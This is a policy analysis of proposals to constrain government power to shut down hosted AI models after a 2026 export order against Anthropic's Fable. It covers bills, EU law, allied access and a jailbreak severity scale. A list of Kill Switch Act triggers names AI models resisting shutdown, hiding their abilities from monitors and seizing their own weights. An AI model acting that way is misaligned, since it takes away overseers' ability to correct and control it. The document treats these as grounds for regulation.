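The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that Congress write a standard into law. CAISI would review models, and BIS could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. To suspend a widely used product in an emergency, the government would have to find in writing that it was causing broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would get the finding within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

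These rules might have prevented the June order, since the government has disclosed no attack that used the Amazon researchers' method. The expiry date would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted only 19 days. Requiring ongoing harm is the proposal's main safety drawback, because a government that learned of a serious flaw before attackers did would have to wait for them to exploit it before revoking access.

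*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes a process closer to the one for ordinary software flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair its safeguards. It would take further action only if the repair failed or there was a credible risk of catastrophe. Before restricting an American closed model, it would also have to show that open-weight or foreign models did not already offer the same capability. The June order would probably have failed this test, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable.

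The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, sets a different threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that one of these had happened outside testing:

- a model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- a model concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
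- people lost control of a model, for example because it gained unauthorised access to its own weights.

The list does not mention jailbreaks by users, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found theirs through testing, so the bill would probably not have authorised the June order. But the bill does not change export law, so Commerce could still have sent the same letter.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and if the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime and has no expiry date. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

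The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is slow when the shutdown power depends on knowing about incidents. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a report within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, and three of its four reporting triggers require no actual harm.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress takes over. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. Once the new Congress takes over, the bill's prospects depend partly on President Trump, who said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

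Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already provides a recall power and also lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can hold talks with the developer first and make any resulting commitments binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026, too late for the Fable dispute.

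In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have let officials order an emergency shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

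| Power | What has to happen first | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Commerce tells the company it needs a licence | Private negotiation, in practice | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A listed incident has occurred | Secretary replies within five days of a request; appeals court | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A breach of the Act or a serious EU-wide risk | EU courts | None fixed |
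| Atlantic Council's proposal | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | An appeals process; notice to Congress in 48 hours | 30 days |

The US Constitution may also require some of these protections. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that restricting access to a hosted model would be a prior restraint, a government limit on speech before it takes place. American courts are very suspicious of such limits.

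### Narrower orders

In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) proposes requiring the government to choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the danger. For example, it could tell a company to disable one capability or suspend one group of users.

Anthropic's repair to Fable was a restriction of this kind, because it blocked the Amazon technique and left most of the model's other uses alone. If the government had ordered the repair instead of the ban, customers would have kept Fable, but the technique would have kept working while Anthropic spent up to two weeks preparing the new classifier. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Sacks says the company had refused a request to fix the problem, so the government may have needed the power to order a repair.

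Blocking one capability works much less well against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks many at once. Banning an account is also limited, because anyone who knows the technique can open another. To help it find jailbreaks, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admits "carries real costs for us with customers".

To restrict a group of users, the supplier must know who belongs to it. Anthropic could ask everyone for a passport, but it described Fable as a product for hundreds of millions of people. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of 200 million legitimate users, it would shut out 2 million. Others would refuse to hand over a document, and they could use a downloaded model without one. A foreign intelligence agency could still pass the check by using an American accomplice or a stolen identity.

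Identity checks are easier to accept when users get something in return. Fable's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic expects to block this work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". A security company might gladly prove its identity to be able to use Fable for this work again. Checking only the users of a few dangerous functions would put off far fewer people than checking everyone, though it would not have let Anthropic comply with an order about nationality.

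### Keeping a service running

The Kill Switch Act lists moving users to a backup system or an earlier version as a possible response to a risk. In June, customers had to switch to Opus 4.8 themselves. Since Fable's return, Anthropic has automatically sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it could probably redirect all of a model's requests the same way.

In the earlier invented example, a firm paid 5 a year for a fallback that reduced its loss in a cut-off from 200 to 40, and it left the hosted model once the yearly risk of a cut-off, p, reached 25%. If the supplier provides the fallback free, the firm can expect 100 − 40p from staying, against 85 from the open-weight model, so it leaves only when p exceeds 15/40, or 37.5%. This holds only if the order leaves the older model available. A fallback from the same supplier would not have helped the federal agencies that had to stop using Claude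 altogether.

Notice is harder to offer in an emergency. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the Fable order. A week's notice would have let customers prepare, but it would also have given attackers a week to use the jailbreak if it had been as dangerous as officials feared. Chavez would require notice and a chance to fix the problem in ordinary cases, with a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies.

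Chavez also wants AI systems that support essential public services, such as health care, to keep running during a full cut-off. The United States has made similar exceptions. It let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program, receive updates for a time after banning the program, and it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running.

The risk of such an exception depends on why the model is being shut down. A known hospital can probably keep the model safely if the problem is misuse by outsiders. But if the model itself is behaving dangerously, a hospital may be one of the worst places to leave it running, and would need the older version instead.

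A contract can promise a fallback or compensation, but no contract lets a supplier disobey a sanctions order. The same limit applies to Microsoft's promises to its European cloud customers. Contracts are more useful against a supplier's own decisions. As an example of such a decision, Chavez cites SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from Washington.

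### Guaranteed access for allies

At the G7 summit in Évian, a few days after the Fable order, America's allies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with US officials. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and that the partners could be countries or companies. President Macron also discussed the idea with AI executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The leaders pledged closer coordination on AI at the end of the summit, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks on access as exploratory and says nobody agreed to anything.

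A similar scheme already existed for Mythos, which Anthropic had given to organisations in more than 15 countries before the order. When the controls ended, the company resumed its plan to add 150 more organisations. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that Commerce can still withdraw access when it sees fit, so being on the list does not guarantee access.

A guarantee for Britain would have kept Fable available to the British public only if Anthropic could tell who was British. A guarantee for named organisations could have worked, because an organisation such as a hospital can have a vetted account. It would have reduced safety only slightly if the organisations controlled their accounts well, though each organisation would be another place where an attacker could steal a password.

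The EU asked for more than a place on a list. In late June, its digital official Roberto Viola warned that American limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). Viola got no guarantee of access, but Reiners reports that France got an informal promise that joining Pax Silica would not oblige the EU to copy American export controls on chips. Washington was therefore willing to reassure its allies about some things.

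The State Department argues that allies are wrong to want their own AI systems. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026), published 11 days after the Fable order, Under Secretary Jacob Helberg imagines forty governments each paying for a national model. Each government would be copying last year's technology for a market too small to support it, while American firms invented the next generation. Helberg would prefer that trusted countries specialise and trade, as the United States did when it bought 5G equipment from allies instead of creating its own manufacturer.

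This is a reasonable argument against building forty similar models, but it does not mention cut-offs. The 5G example supports the Europeans' request, because the United States chose suppliers it trusted and kept Huawei out. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) argues that Washington should offer its allies a stake in the technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

Chavez's plan comes closest to what the EU wants. The US government would promise to cut off a trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. The list ends with "similar damaging actions", which a future administration could interpret broadly. The government would also have to name the legal power it was using, so that it couldn't present a cut-off as the supplier's decision.

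The dispute over the International Criminal Court shows why this would help. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the Court itself had decided to disconnect its prosecutor. Chavez writes that Microsoft corrected this testimony after news reports indicated that it had warned the Court that it would lose service entirely unless it cut him off.

Chavez would start with deals under the American AI Exports Program, which GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes as a menu of complete AI packages from US-led groups of companies. The promises could also help American companies qualify under the EU's proposed cloud law. But Lawfare explains that a level 2 provider would have to show that foreign governments cannot switch off its service, and a promise not to switch it off doesn't prove that they lack the ability.

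### Giving other states a say

A guarantee would be stronger if Washington could not decide alone when an exception applied. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" so that countries apply similar standards. He did not ask for a veto. Shared control is the least developed of the proposals.

The monitoring of payments offers a partial precedent. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting records from SWIFT, European governments won oversight of each request. They had leverage because SWIFT is based in Belgium. Anthropic and its leading competitors are American, so allies would need Congress to give them a role.

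The voting rule would determine how much safety this costs. Suppose, in an invented example, that each of five states has a 90% chance of supporting a shutdown within a day when the danger is real, and a 20% chance when it is not. If they decide independently, the chances of a shutdown are:

| Who must agree | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| One named state | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | Over 99.9% | 67% |
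| At least three of the five | 99% | 6% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

A majority vote does better than a single government on both counts, while requiring unanimity would block two in five necessary shutdowns. But real governments would not decide independently, because they would probably see the same American evidence, some of it secret, and might follow Washington's lead. That would make a majority vote less accurate than it is in the table, and it would still take longer than a decision by one government.

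Britain's AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, so at least one ally could have given an informed opinion in June. An outside body could also apply published conditions, as the IAEA does for its fuel bank. But if the US government ordered an American company to stop, a foreign vote could keep the model running only if someone outside the United States had the weights. Each extra copy of the weights would also need protection from theft.

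### Scoring jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious the Amazon finding was. Software engineers have a common scale for the severity of ordinary flaws, but there was no agreed scale for jailbreaks. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. It combines scores for four things:

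1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack or target it works on
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
4. how easily an attacker could find out about it.

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it if the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

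Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects it.

If Anthropic's account of its own tests is right, the Amazon finding would also score zero, because much weaker models could do the same things. Sacks described a working cyber weapon, which would score much higher. A shared scale would not have settled this disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to whether other available models could do what Fable had done, which testers could have checked in a few days.

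The scale does not set a level that would justify a shutdown. The companies writing it also have an interest in low scores, although the rule against lowering a score gives some protection. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it would not help with a model that escaped its developer's control.

Scores also depend on which models attackers can already download. As open-weight models improve, jailbreaks of closed models will add less to what attackers can do, so fewer jailbreaks will score highly enough to justify a shutdown. This is sensible in each individual case, because shutting down one model achieves little if another can do the same harm. But it also means that developers who release powerful weights weaken the case for shutting down closed models.

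### A promise that binds

Customers will value a guarantee only if they expect the government to keep it when that is inconvenient. Chavez describes the present situation as "permanent power, temporary restraint". Export and sanctions powers come from laws that only Congress can repeal, but a president can cancel an executive order in a day. President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office.

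Public promises have some force even without a law. American officials have called their assurance of chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", and breaking it without a good reason would damage their credibility with other buyers. A law would be stronger, though a later Congress could change it. In the formal model of payment networks, restraint keeps users only if the supplier can commit to it.

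The firmest way to promise users that they won't be cut off is to remove the ability to do it. Chavez gives the example of GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and seven years later it promised that new satellites would lack the ability to degrade it. The AI equivalent would be to give allies copies of a model that nobody in America could turn off. That would fully reassure them, but it would make an emergency shutdown impossible.

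A law could instead let the government act at once in an emergency and require it to justify the order soon afterwards. For example, an order could lapse after seven days unless an independent reviewer confirmed the danger. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on 19 June, 12 days before Fable came back, unless the reviewer had upheld it. If the reviewer were slow, however, a dangerous model could come back online before its developer had repaired it. The law would also have to stop the government from reissuing the same order every week.

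### Telling political grounds from safety grounds

Another proposal is to rule out political cut-offs but leave safety shutdowns unrestricted. Suppose the firm in the earlier example puts the yearly chance of a political cut-off at 8% and that of a genuine safety shutdown at 2%. Without a fallback, it leaves the hosted model if the total risk is above 7.5%, so it would leave at 10%. A guarantee it fully believed would reduce the risk to 2%, and one it half believed would reduce it to 6%. Either would keep the firm on the hosted model.

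A drawback of the full guarantee is that at 2% the firm no longer thinks a fallback is worth buying, so a real emergency would cost it 200 instead of 40. Governments that offer a guarantee would therefore have good reason to also require fallbacks for essential services.

The larger problem is that a government with political motives can still cite safety. The administration that issued the Fable order cited a security concern, but it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and could have acted for both reasons. A rule against political cut-offs would have changed nothing in June unless someone else had the authority to judge the government's reasons.

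Courts can examine motives, but they are slow. Judge Lin took six months to rule on Anthropic's supply-chain designation. CAISI has the technical skill to assess a jailbreak within days, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable order. An allied institute such as AISI is more independent of Washington, though its own government wants access to the models.

A reviewer might judge an order by what it does rather than by the motive behind it. Maldonado's test is whether the same capability is available elsewhere. A second test could be whether the government was treating similar models alike. The June order does badly on both, since other models could reproduce the finding and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

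A government could still pass both tests while acting out of spite, but the shutdown would remove a real danger. The tests would not prevent the opposite abuse, in which a government leaves a dangerous model online because its developer is a political ally.
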